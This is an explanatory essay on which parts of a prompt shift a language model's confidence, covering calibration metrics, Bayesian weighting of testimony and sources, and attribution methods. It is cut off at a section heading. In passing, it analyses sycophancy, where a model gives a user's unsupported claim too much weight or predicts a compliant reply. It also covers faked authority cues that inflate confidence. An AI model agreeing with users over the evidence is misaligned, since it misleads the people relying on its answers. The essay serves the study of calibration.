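# Which parts of a prompt make a language model confident, and whether they should

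## What a model's confidence is and how it is measured

A large language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking tokens according to those probabilities. The model is confident in an answer to the extent that it treats the answer as probable. Developers use confidence to decide whether a system should show an answer, attach a warning to it, search for more information or pass the case to a person. Users rarely see a confidence figure, so they judge the model's confidence from its wording.

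A model's confidence depends on the question and on everything else in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. Researchers try to determine which parts of a prompt change confidence, by how much, and whether a rational reasoner's confidence would change too.

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day, (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Mars, and gives B a probability of 0.60. That confidence is right if the model answers about 60% of such questions correctly. If the user adds "a professor thinks it is B", the model's confidence should rise only to the extent that professors do well on questions like this one, and a professor of Roman law may do no better than anyone else. If a search system instead adds a passage stating that Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and Saturn in a little over ten and a half, a reader who trusts the passage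 has the answer. Confidence should then rise close to 1, falling short only by the chance that the passage is wrong. A model whose confidence rises to 0.95 in both cases is giving the professor's title as much weight as the measured rotation times.

### The parts of a prompt

The person who types a question usually writes only a small part of the prompt. A full one can contain:

- System instructions, which a developer places ahead of the conversation to set the model's role, tone and rules. Some come with the software. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, note that the Qwen2.5 models insert a default line about who made them.
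- The chat template, the hidden markers that tell the model which text is the user's and which is its own.
- The question, with its answer options, their order and layout, and any remark about what the user or somebody else believes.
- Examples, meaning solved questions that show the model what kind of answer to give.
- Retrieved passages, the documents that a search system adds.
- Earlier turns of the conversation.
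- The model's own answer and reasoning. Each token the model writes joins the text from which it computes the next one, so a model that answers first and rates its answer afterwards has that answer in front of it as input.

### Five ways to read confidence

For a multiple-choice question the most direct reading is the token probability of the option letter. Suppose the model's first token is B with probability 0.40, A with 0.10, and C and D with 0.05 each. The remaining 0.40 goes to tokens that are not letters, such as the opening word of a sentence. Many researchers divide by the total for the letters:

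confidence in B = P(B) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)] = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

Others keep the raw 0.40. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that both figures describe only the first token. Neither is the probability of the answer a model reaches after writing out its reasoning.

The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.60. The geometric mean still scores only one wording of the answer. A model can be confident of a fact but split its probability between two wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", an example from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022).

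The same researchers introduced a measure that avoids this problem, called P(True). They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability the model gives to "True". Without solved examples in the prompt, their models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, whatever the proposed answer. Adding solved examples improved calibration. On short-answer tasks, the models' judgments also improved when the prompt included several of the model's own sampled answers alongside the proposed one.

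Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang use a common version, which asks for a short answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model instead picks one of ten phrases, each tied to a range, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the numbers are coarse. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that models favour multiples of five and sometimes state less than 25% confidence on four-option questions, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

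Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and count how often it gives each answer. If 7 of 10 samples give B, the agreement is 0.7. This takes ten runs instead of one, and it measures only how consistently the model answers, so a model that has learned a false fact can still have an agreement of 1.0.

Finally, readers infer a model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Hedging phrases do convey a level of confidence to readers, but only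 approximately. Terranova and colleagues asked roughly ten crowdworkers in each of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase might convey. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English, and Japanese speakers rated strongly certain phrases lower than speakers of the other languages did.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Model developers seldom publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

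The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into groups of similar confidence, most often ten equal-width bins, and compare each group's accuracy (acc) with its mean confidence (conf):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

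Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives ten answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1.07 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | | 0.18 | 2.44 |

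The ECE is 0.18. ECE ignores direction, so the model's overconfidence at 0.9 and 0.7 and its underconfidence at 0.4 all count as error. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 in the top row adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the squared errors, and the wrong one adds 0.81. The squared errors for all ten answers total 2.44, which gives a Brier score of 0.244.

Both scores can also change when only accuracy changes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). The paper uses this result to criticise comparisons between models, but the arithmetic applies equally to one model under two prompts. If q is 0.9 and a hint raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.17, although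 confidence stays the same. A study that reports only a better ECE after adding text to a prompt has therefore not shown that the text affected confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers above form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7, so the AUROC is 16.5/24, or 0.69.

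Replacing all ten confidences with 0.6 lowers the ECE to zero, because accuracy is 60%. The Brier score improves slightly, to 0.240, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the confidence no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same constant 0.6 to argue that calibration alone does little to help someone decide which answers to trust.

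*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) splits the Brier score into a squared calibration error and the variation in outcomes that remains among answers of equal confidence. These parts are 0.047 and 0.197 for the ten original answers, compared with 0 and 0.240 for the flat 0.6. The original confidences were badly scaled but carried more information than the flat 0.6, and rescaling them to 0.80, 0.33 and 0.50 would lower the Brier score to 0.197.

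Poor discrimination is harder to repair than poor scaling. Yona and colleagues report typical AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, they had to discard 52% of the right answers to reduce errors to 5%. People who see only the model's wording are much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's own probabilities are. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' probabilities reached an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60.

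### How far the readings disagree

Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence on the same multiple-choice questions, using 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Option-letter probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedging words, and stated percentages. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsened the calibration of the first two measures and improved that of the other two. The ranking changed when a smaller set of models answered in free text. Hedging words then had a lower expected calibration error than token probability (0.490 against 0.537), though both figures are poor.

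The choice of score also matters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three confidence scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples correlated best with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). But when only the most confident answers were kept, stated confidence left the fewest errors. Fifty questions are too few to establish which score is best.

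Kim and Kang showed that a model's token probability for the same answer can change with the text before it. They asked each of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, and each model wrote a short answer and a stated probability. The researchers then placed each answer after different texts and measured its token probability again, keeping the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed. The answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after the plain question and 0.732 in the prompt that had produced them.

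| Reading of the same answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 |
| Token score after the plain question | 0.568 |
| Token score in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Rescaling cannot explain the difference, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A researcher would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than token scores read after the plain question, but worse than token scores read in the original prompt. The better reading changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under AUROC, and also in 8 under ECE, counting only reversals that the statistical intervals support.

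Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability raised the token scores but barely changed their ranking. A plausible explanation is that a model given a plain question spreads its probability over many ways of starting a reply, and a short answer with no introduction is only one of them. If so, the low score reflects an unlikely format more than doubt about the fact.

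An answer's token score also depends on where the answer came from. Kim and Kang had the same model answer each question twice, once under a prompt that requests a probability and once under an instruction to answer briefly. When both answers were scored after the plain question, their token scores differed by 0.008 on average. When both were scored inside the probability prompt, the answer written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher. So a cut-off that a developer sets using a model's own answers will not suit answers from other sources.

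Stated confidence is no more reliable for such answers. When the researchers supplied answers for the model to rate, it rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one, and gave both the same rating in 46% of pairs. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised stated confidence by 0.114, about twice the gap between correct and wrong answers. The models also rated their own wrong answers slightly higher than other models' wrong answers.

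The effect of context on token scores persisted in models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in models without post-training, and the tests covered only short English answers given without prior reasoning. With lettered options, the effect nearly disappeared in four of the five models, but not in Qwen3.5-9B. Prompt experiments that score option letters are therefore more reliable than those that score free text, where an added sentence can change how the model would phrase a reply as well as what it treats as true. However, Terranova and colleagues found that the ECE of letter scores rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the prompt also requested a hedged answer.

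### Errors that cancel

Even a sound measurement of confidence can mislead when researchers average it over different kinds of prompt. In the earlier example of the professor and the passage, a model might answer 100 questions with each addition. Without either addition, it is right 60% of the time and its confidence is 0.60. Both additions raise its confidence to 0.75. The professors in this example know no more than the model, so their opinions leave accuracy at 60%, while the passages raise it to 90%.

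| Prompts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a professor's opinion | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 too high |
| 100 with a relevant passage | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 too low |
| All 200 together | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |

The expected calibration error (ECE) over the 200 prompts is zero, even though the model's confidence in every answer is wrong for that kind of prompt. The model gives too much weight to the professor and too little to the passage.

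Detommaso and colleagues also point out that a score that is perfectly calibrated overall can be overconfident on one subject, such as academic citations, and underconfident on another, such as state capitals. They address this with multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each of many overlapping groups of prompts and answers.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) report a real case almost as clear-cut as the invented one. They trained a separate predictor to estimate whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right, and corrected it until it was calibrated on each topic. Among computer-security answers that the predictor gave a 70% to 80% chance of being right, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written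 reasoning included several plausible options, and 90.6% when it didn't, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. These groups are based on the model's reasoning rather than on cues in the prompt, but an overall average can hide differences between cues in the same way, so a study of prompt cues has to report confidence and accuracy separately for each cue.

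## Theory: what ought to change a reasoner's confidence

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy for each cue shows whether the model gives that cue the right weight over many prompts. For a single prompt, the right weight comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how far evidence should move a reasoner's confidence. Philosophers and psychologists have applied the rule to testimony, meaning anything a person learns from what others say or write. Most of a prompt is testimony in this sense.

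### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take a two-way version of the question about planets: which has the shorter day, Jupiter or Saturn? A reasoner with no information gives each planet 50%. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here they are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

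An astronomer answers "Jupiter". This astronomer gets 80% of such questions right, whichever planet is the answer, and so would say "Jupiter" with probability 0.8 if the answer is Jupiter and 0.2 if it is Saturn. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, and confidence in Jupiter rises to 80%.

The clause "whichever planet is the answer" matters because somebody who says "Jupiter" to every question may often be right, but their answer is no evidence, since they would have given it anyway. A ratio below 1 lowers confidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the example of a known liar, whose assertion of a claim makes the opposite more likely.

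Confidence ends at 80%, the astronomer's own accuracy, only because it started at 50%. If a reasoner was already 95% sure of Jupiter, the same remark raises the odds from 19:1 to 76:1, or 98.7%. Confidence rises by 30 percentage points in the first case and less than 4 in the second, but the log-odds rise by ln 4 = 1.39 in both. This makes shifts in log-odds easier to compare between questions than shifts in percentage points.

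The number of options matters too. If the astronomer is right 80% of the time on four-option questions and spreads the errors evenly, the probability of picking any particular wrong option is 0.2/3 = 0.067, and the likelihood ratio is 12. A reasoner who starts at 25% confidence again reaches 80%. Being right 80% of the time is harder with four options, so the astronomer's answer is stronger evidence.

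### Weighing each part of a prompt

| What the prompt adds to the two-way question | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% |
| An astronomer, right 80% of the time, says Jupiter | 4 | 80% |
| A second, independent astronomer agrees | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
| The first astronomer's remark appears again, copied | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| A second report agrees, with an even chance of being a copy | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86% |
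| Only a user, right 55% of the time, says Jupiter | 1.22 | 55% |
| Bold type or a new layout | 1 | 50% |

A user who is right 55% of the time is barely better than chance, so their objection should change the odds by a factor of only 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. If the astronomer has said "Jupiter" and this user objects that it is Saturn, the odds on Jupiter fall from 4 to 3.27 and confidence falls from 80% to 77%. Repeating the objection more firmly should change nothing further, unless users who are right repeat themselves more often than users who are wrong. Researchers can therefore measure sycophancy by comparing the shift in a model's confidence with the shift that Bayes' rule requires.

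The 55% figure depends on the topic as much as on the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends, who are very reliable about their own taste in music and less reliable about politics. Users likewise know their own symptoms, their budget and the error message on their screen, so a model has good reason to accept such reports. But neither users nor the professor of Roman law have special access to facts about how planets rotate.

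The layout of a prompt should affect a reasoner's confidence only where it correlates with the correct answer. If the writers of a test put the right answer first in 52% of two-way questions, position alone justifies 52% confidence in the first answer on that test, and no change in confidence elsewhere. A system instruction that the model is an expert astronomer describes the model, so it provides no information about either planet in a question comparing two.

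The model's own earlier answer adds little new evidence, since it came from the same knowledge the model would use to answer again. Written reasoning can add something, because the model may work out a consequence it had not yet computed. Bayes' rule in its plain form does not account for this gain, because it assumes that the reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows.

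### Source and content together

A named expert who only gives an answer supplies one number, a reliability. A retrieved passage has contents of its own, and both the contents and the source affect what it is worth. Hahn and colleagues combine the two by averaging over whether the source is reliable:

P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

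The same sum with "false" in place of "true" gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a passage gives measured rotation times that favour Jupiter. The passage has a 60% chance of being reliable. Reliable measurements would settle the matter, while unreliable ones favour either planet equally often. The probability of this report is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if Jupiter is the answer and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is not. The ratio is 4, no higher than for the astronomer's unsupported claim.

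| Likelihood ratio of the contents, if reliable | Confidence, source certainly reliable | Confidence, source 60% likely to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 74% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The source limits how confident a reasoner should be, however good the contents are, and the effects of source and contents do not simply add. A model that raised its confidence by one fixed amount for a respected publisher and another for detailed figures would make mistakes even if both amounts were right on average.

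People seem to consider both the reliability of a source and the strength of its evidence. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which one speaker defends a claim, such as that a drug is safe because either one or fifty experiments found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students rated how convinced the listener should be. Ratings rose with the better source and with the stronger evidence, and rose further when the two came together.

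In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink works, before and after reading an argument from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. An argument based on sports stars' endorsements changed their ratings more when it came from the watchdog. The source made no significant difference for a strong argument with test results or a very weak one about orange bubbles. This pattern is consistent with Bayes' rule, but so are many others, and the rating scale was too coarse to recover likelihood ratios. The experiments show that people let source and content interact, but not whether they give each the right weight.

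According to the same paper, people who seem to violate Bayes' rule in an experiment may be reasoning correctly. In a classic task, experimenters draw coloured chips from a bag and ask which of several known mixtures it holds. People revise their estimates less than the rule requires, and psychologists long treated this as an error. But experimenters often fixed the draws in advance, and a participant who suspects this is right to revise less. A model whose confidence changes too little after it reads a supplied passage may likewise be discounting the source, so a fair test has to establish how reliable the source is.

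### Copies and second opinions

What a second report is worth depends on how its author came to agree. Goldman, a philosopher, proves this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). When X has already endorsed a claim and Y then endorses it too, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees | X endorses it, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X endorses it, claim false)

For two independent astronomers, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which brings the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A disciple who believes whatever the guru believes is exactly as reliable as the guru, but agrees with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong. The ratio is therefore 1, and the disciple's agreement adds nothing. If Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.4/0.4 = 1 and Y still adds nothing.

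Text on the web often falls between independence and copying. Suppose the second report has a 0.5 probability of being a copy and is otherwise an independent judgement by someone as good as the first astronomer. It agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1 and confidence to 86%. An even chance of copying therefore reduces the log-odds the report adds by about 70%, from 1.39 to 0.41.

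Goldman describes two ways Y can be independent of X without ignoring X. Y may have separate access to the facts, as a second eyewitness does, or may check X's reasons for flaws that X missed and find none. In both cases, Y had some chance of catching a mistake. Ten websites that reprint a press release therefore add no support for its claims, unlike a single site that confirms them against the data.

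A prompt seldom shows how an author reached a view. Goldman discusses an objection from John Pollock, who holds that a reasoner may assume sources are independent until there is evidence against it. Goldman replies that people in the same field take their views from a common third party so often that independence is a poor default. Goldman has the better case for prompts, because search systems choose pages that are similar to the question and therefore to each other.

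### Majorities

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for trusting a majority. If voters are each right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of one another, then the majority is more likely to be right the more people vote, and its accuracy approaches 100%. A majority of three astronomers who are each right 80% of the time is right 90% of the time. A majority of 101 users who are each right 55% of the time is right about 84% of the time.

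These figures are averages over all possible votes, and a reasoner who sees the actual count can judge more accurately. Opposing votes from equally reliable, independent people cancel out, so only the margin matters. A 51 to 50 split among the users has a likelihood ratio of 1.22, the same as one user's opinion, so "most people think" is weak evidence when the margin is unknown.

Votes can be dependent even when people vote in secret and never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that such voters share: the same evidence, the same concepts and methods, and the same noise or heat in the room. When the evidence misleads one voter, it probably misleads the others. In a newer version of the jury theorem that accounts for these shared causes, larger groups still do better, but the quality of what they share limits their accuracy. If the common evidence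 points the right way in 90% of cases and misleads in the rest, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% as the number of voters grows.

A few independent sources can also outweigh a larger group that repeats a single source. Suppose one source that is right 80% of the time says "Saturn" and five others repeat it, while two independent sources, each also right 80% of the time, say "Jupiter". The six sources for Saturn together contribute one factor of 4, and the two for Jupiter contribute 16, so the odds are 4 to 1 for Jupiter.

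### Checked arguments and screening off

Authority loses most of its value once the reasoner has checked the argument behind it. The astronomer's opinion is evidence about Jupiter because astronomers look at measurements, and the measurements depend on how the planet turns. Truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the opinion. If the opinion has no other connection with the truth, a reasoner who has the evidence learns nothing more from the opinion:

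P(true | evidence, opinion) = P(true | evidence)

When an opinion rests only on evidence the reasoner already has, the evidence is said to screen off the opinion. If a trusted passage with the rotation times justifies odds of 99 to 1, and the astronomer relied on those same times, confidence should be 99% with or without the astronomer. Multiplying the odds by 4 for the astronomer's opinion would give 99.7% and count the measurements twice. The order doesn't matter. If the astronomer speaks first and confidence rises to 80%, the passage should then multiply the odds by only about 25.

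In practice, an author's authority is still some evidence even after a reader has seen the argument, because a specialist may know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and judging whether a step is sound can take years of training. Goldman separates claims that a layperson can check from those that only specialists can, and expects the specialist claims to make up much of any expert's argument. If a reader cannot follow the argument, the author's expertise remains relevant however carefully they have read it. A language model should therefore rely on the author's standing in proportion to its own chance of missing a mistake.

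What an authority leaves out can also be evidence. Hahn and colleagues cite a reference letter that calls an applicant punctual and polite. If the writer knows the applicant's academic work, the letter should lower a reader's opinion of the applicant, because a referee with anything better to report would have reported it. The same remark from a stranger should not lower the reader's opinion.

### How far to defer to experts

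Some philosophers think an expert's word should replace a layperson's own reasons altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony calls this position preemption and credits an influential version to Linda Zagzebski. One argument for it is that experts have usually considered whatever the layperson knows and weighed it better, so a layperson who adds those considerations back in counts them twice. The expert's opinion makes the layperson's evidence redundant, which is screening off in the other direction.

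That argument works only where the expert has seen the evidence. *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices* (Leonard, 2025) describes a hiker who knows that someone has painted a poison oak to look like poison ivy. A botanist who doesn't know this says it is poison ivy, and the hiker should not defer. Defenders of preemption agree, and build this condition into their definition of an authority.

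Leonard's own objection concerns people who are almost experts. A medical intern tells a patient that she has condition A, and an experienced physician then agrees. Leonard argues that she should be at least slightly more confident than a patient who saw only the physician. Under preemption she should not, because the physician's opinion replaces the intern's. If, for illustration, the physician is right 90% of the time, the intern is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds that the diagnosis is right are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. In Leonard's case the figure is lower, because both read the same test results and the physician hears the intern's diagnosis first. It stays above 90% as long as the two are more likely to agree when the physician is right than when the physician is wrong.

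Another objection to preemption is that it protects bad claims. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a pastor, reliable in other matters, who tells a believer that women are inherently inferior. If the pastor's word replaces every other reason, the believer has no reason left to reject the claim. Leonard prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose word is stronger evidence than other people's but should still be weighed with the rest. Bayes' rule fits that view, with full deference as a special case when the adviser has already used everything the listener knows.

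### When reliability is unknown

The examples so far assume that a source's accuracy is known, but a prompt almost never supplies it. Philosophers disagree about when a listener may believe a speaker whose accuracy is unknown. Reductionists say the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, since otherwise people could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger they had no reason to doubt. Non-reductionists allow trust by default, and point to travellers who reasonably follow a stranger's directions to their hotel.

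A Bayesian reasoner who doesn't know how reliable a source is can average over the possibilities. If the source is equally likely to be right 55% or 95% of the time, its first report warrants the same confidence as one from a source known to be right 75% of the time. After three correct answers, the probability that the source is the 95% kind rises from 50% to 84%, which justifies 88% confidence in its next report.

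Averaging still needs a starting estimate, and reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about what it should be. Strangers in the street have little reason to mislead a traveller, but the text that reaches a model comes from advertisers and attackers as well as honest writers. Guerrero suggests in *Living with Ignorance* that most people usually cannot tell which experts have biases or competing interests. A sensible default for a model therefore depends on where it works. It should start with more trust in a company's own manuals than in the results of an open web search.

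Knowing a source's interests helps a reasoner decide how much to trust it, though less directly than it might appear. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of company-sponsored ones. A favourable conclusion is weak evidence about a particular drug if nearly every company-sponsored study reaches one. However, the gap alone does not prove bias, since companies may fund studies of drugs that already look promising.

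### Cues that people can fake

A cue can be good evidence in a model's training text but poor evidence when the model is used. Suppose a scholarly style appears in 80% of true passages and 20% of false ones in the training text. Its likelihood ratio is 4, and a model is right to learn it. Then writers of false passages find out that the style persuades. If half of them start using it every time, it appears in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of false passages, and the ratio falls to 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. With even prior odds, confidence in a passage written in this style should then be 57%, but a model that still uses the old ratio gives 80%. If all of them adopt the style, the ratio is 0.8, and the style should lower confidence from 50% to 44%.

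Goldman notes that quick, smooth replies can be a sign of mastery, but that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without it. Titles are even easier to fake in a prompt, because a user can write "a professor told me" when no professor exists. If 30% of such quotations are invented, and the invented ones favour each of the two planets equally often, then a quotation attributed to a source that is right 80% of the time justifies 71% confidence.

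Part of the remedy is to give more weight to cues that are hard to fake. Anyone can type false rotation times, but they can be checked against other records, which isn't possible with a confident tone. Developers can also verify where a passage came from before adding it to the prompt, and estimate a cue's likelihood ratio on the material the system actually receives.

### Agreement without truth

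Reports seem more believable when they fit together. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that coherence raises confidence, other things being equal, when the reports come from independent and partially reliable sources. Otherwise, coherence is little evidence of truth, since even a novel can be perfectly consistent.

Agreement on something unlikely can be especially strong evidence. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in the same two philosophers' book *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. For example, two independent witnesses each have an even chance of knowing the answer and otherwise pick at random. If they agree on one of two options, confidence in it rises from 50% to 90%. If they agree on one of a hundred options, it rises from 1% to 99%, because two guessers would rarely pick the same one.

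The reasoning fails if one witness copied the other, because copying would also make them report the same unusual detail. Two retrieved passages that give the same strange figure may both be accurate, or they may have taken it from the same source. A reasoner has to consider how likely copying was before it treats the match as confirmation.

Agreement among independent reports also provides no evidence if each report provides none on its own. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, an essay on the blog Fake Nous, considers witnesses who have no individual credibility, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the reports are independent given the truth, their combined ratio is still 1, even when a hundred random guesses happen to agree.

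### Predicting text and judging truth

All of this describes a reasoner who wants to know which planet has the shorter day. But a language model learns by predicting text, and the next word depends on how people write as well as on how fast the planets rotate.

Suppose the user who is right 55% of the time has said "Saturn", and nothing else bears on the question. Confidence in Saturn should then be 55%. Suppose also that in 30% of similar conversations the reply just repeats the user's answer, and that in the other 70% replies name Saturn as often as it is correct. A perfect predictor of the next word would give "Saturn" a token probability of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.685. This correctly predicts how often the reply will be "Saturn", but it is 13.5 percentage points higher than the probability that Saturn is the right answer.

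Repetition can have the same effect. A phrase that has occurred three times in a document is often likely to occur again, whether or not it is true.

One reply is that prediction teaches a model a lot about truth, because knowledgeable writers mostly state true things. Post-training can then reward correct answers and reduce the share of answers that merely go along with the user, though it can also increase that share if raters prefer agreement. Another is to have the model judge a proposed answer, as P(True) does, but "True" is also a predicted word, and a person who wants to please the user will write it too.

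Researchers can apply Bayes' rule to a model without knowing what goes on inside it. If 55% of the answers proposed by a group of users are right, a model that assigns those answers a probability of 69% is overconfident, whether it misjudged the evidence or correctly predicted a compliant reply.

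## Methods for tracing confidence to parts of the prompt

Bayes' rule determines how much each part of a prompt should change a reasoner's confidence. To compare a model with that standard, researchers need to know how much each part actually changed the model's confidence. This requires separating the effects of many parts acting at once. Attribution means dividing a change in a model's output among parts of its input.

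Before using any attribution method, a researcher must decide how to divide the prompt (into words, sentences, passages or whole turns), which output to explain (such as the token probability of option B), and what replaces an absent part (nothing, a neutral sentence or a different remark). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none of them is free of such assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

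### Deleting a part

The simplest method is to remove one part of the prompt, run the model again and subtract the new probability of its answer from the original. Suppose a model gives the answer "Jupiter" a probability of 0.95 when the prompt contains a professor's remark and a passage on rotation times. The probability is 0.70 without the passage and 0.93 without the remark, so the deletion scores are 25 percentage points for the passage and 2 for the remark. Researchers also call this method leave-one-out attribution.

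Deletion works with any measure of confidence, including a number a commercial model states in its reply. A prompt with n parts takes n + 1 runs, or several times that if the measurement varies from run to run, so long documents require a lot of computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a way to approximate all the deletion scores at once with fewer runs, provided the model's behaviour meets a stability condition. Earlier shortcuts reuse computation for text that the prompts share, or run a model that needs less computation instead of the original.

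A researcher who deletes parts has to follow the same answer throughout. In this example, deleting a part changes the model's top answer from A to B:

| Prompt | A | B | C | Top answer's probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the part | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| Without the part | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.16 |

The top answer's probability is 70% in both prompts, so confidence looks unchanged, even though the part raised the probability of A from 20% to 70%. Entropy doesn't show the change either, because it depends only on how spread out the probabilities are. Stated confidence would also hide it if the model said "70% sure" after each answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the probability of A in both prompts and recording separately whether the top answer changed.

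Measuring option letters is safer than measuring a free-text reply, because deleting part of the prompt can also change the reply's wording. Kim and Kang's experiments ran into this problem.

### Swapping a part for an alternative

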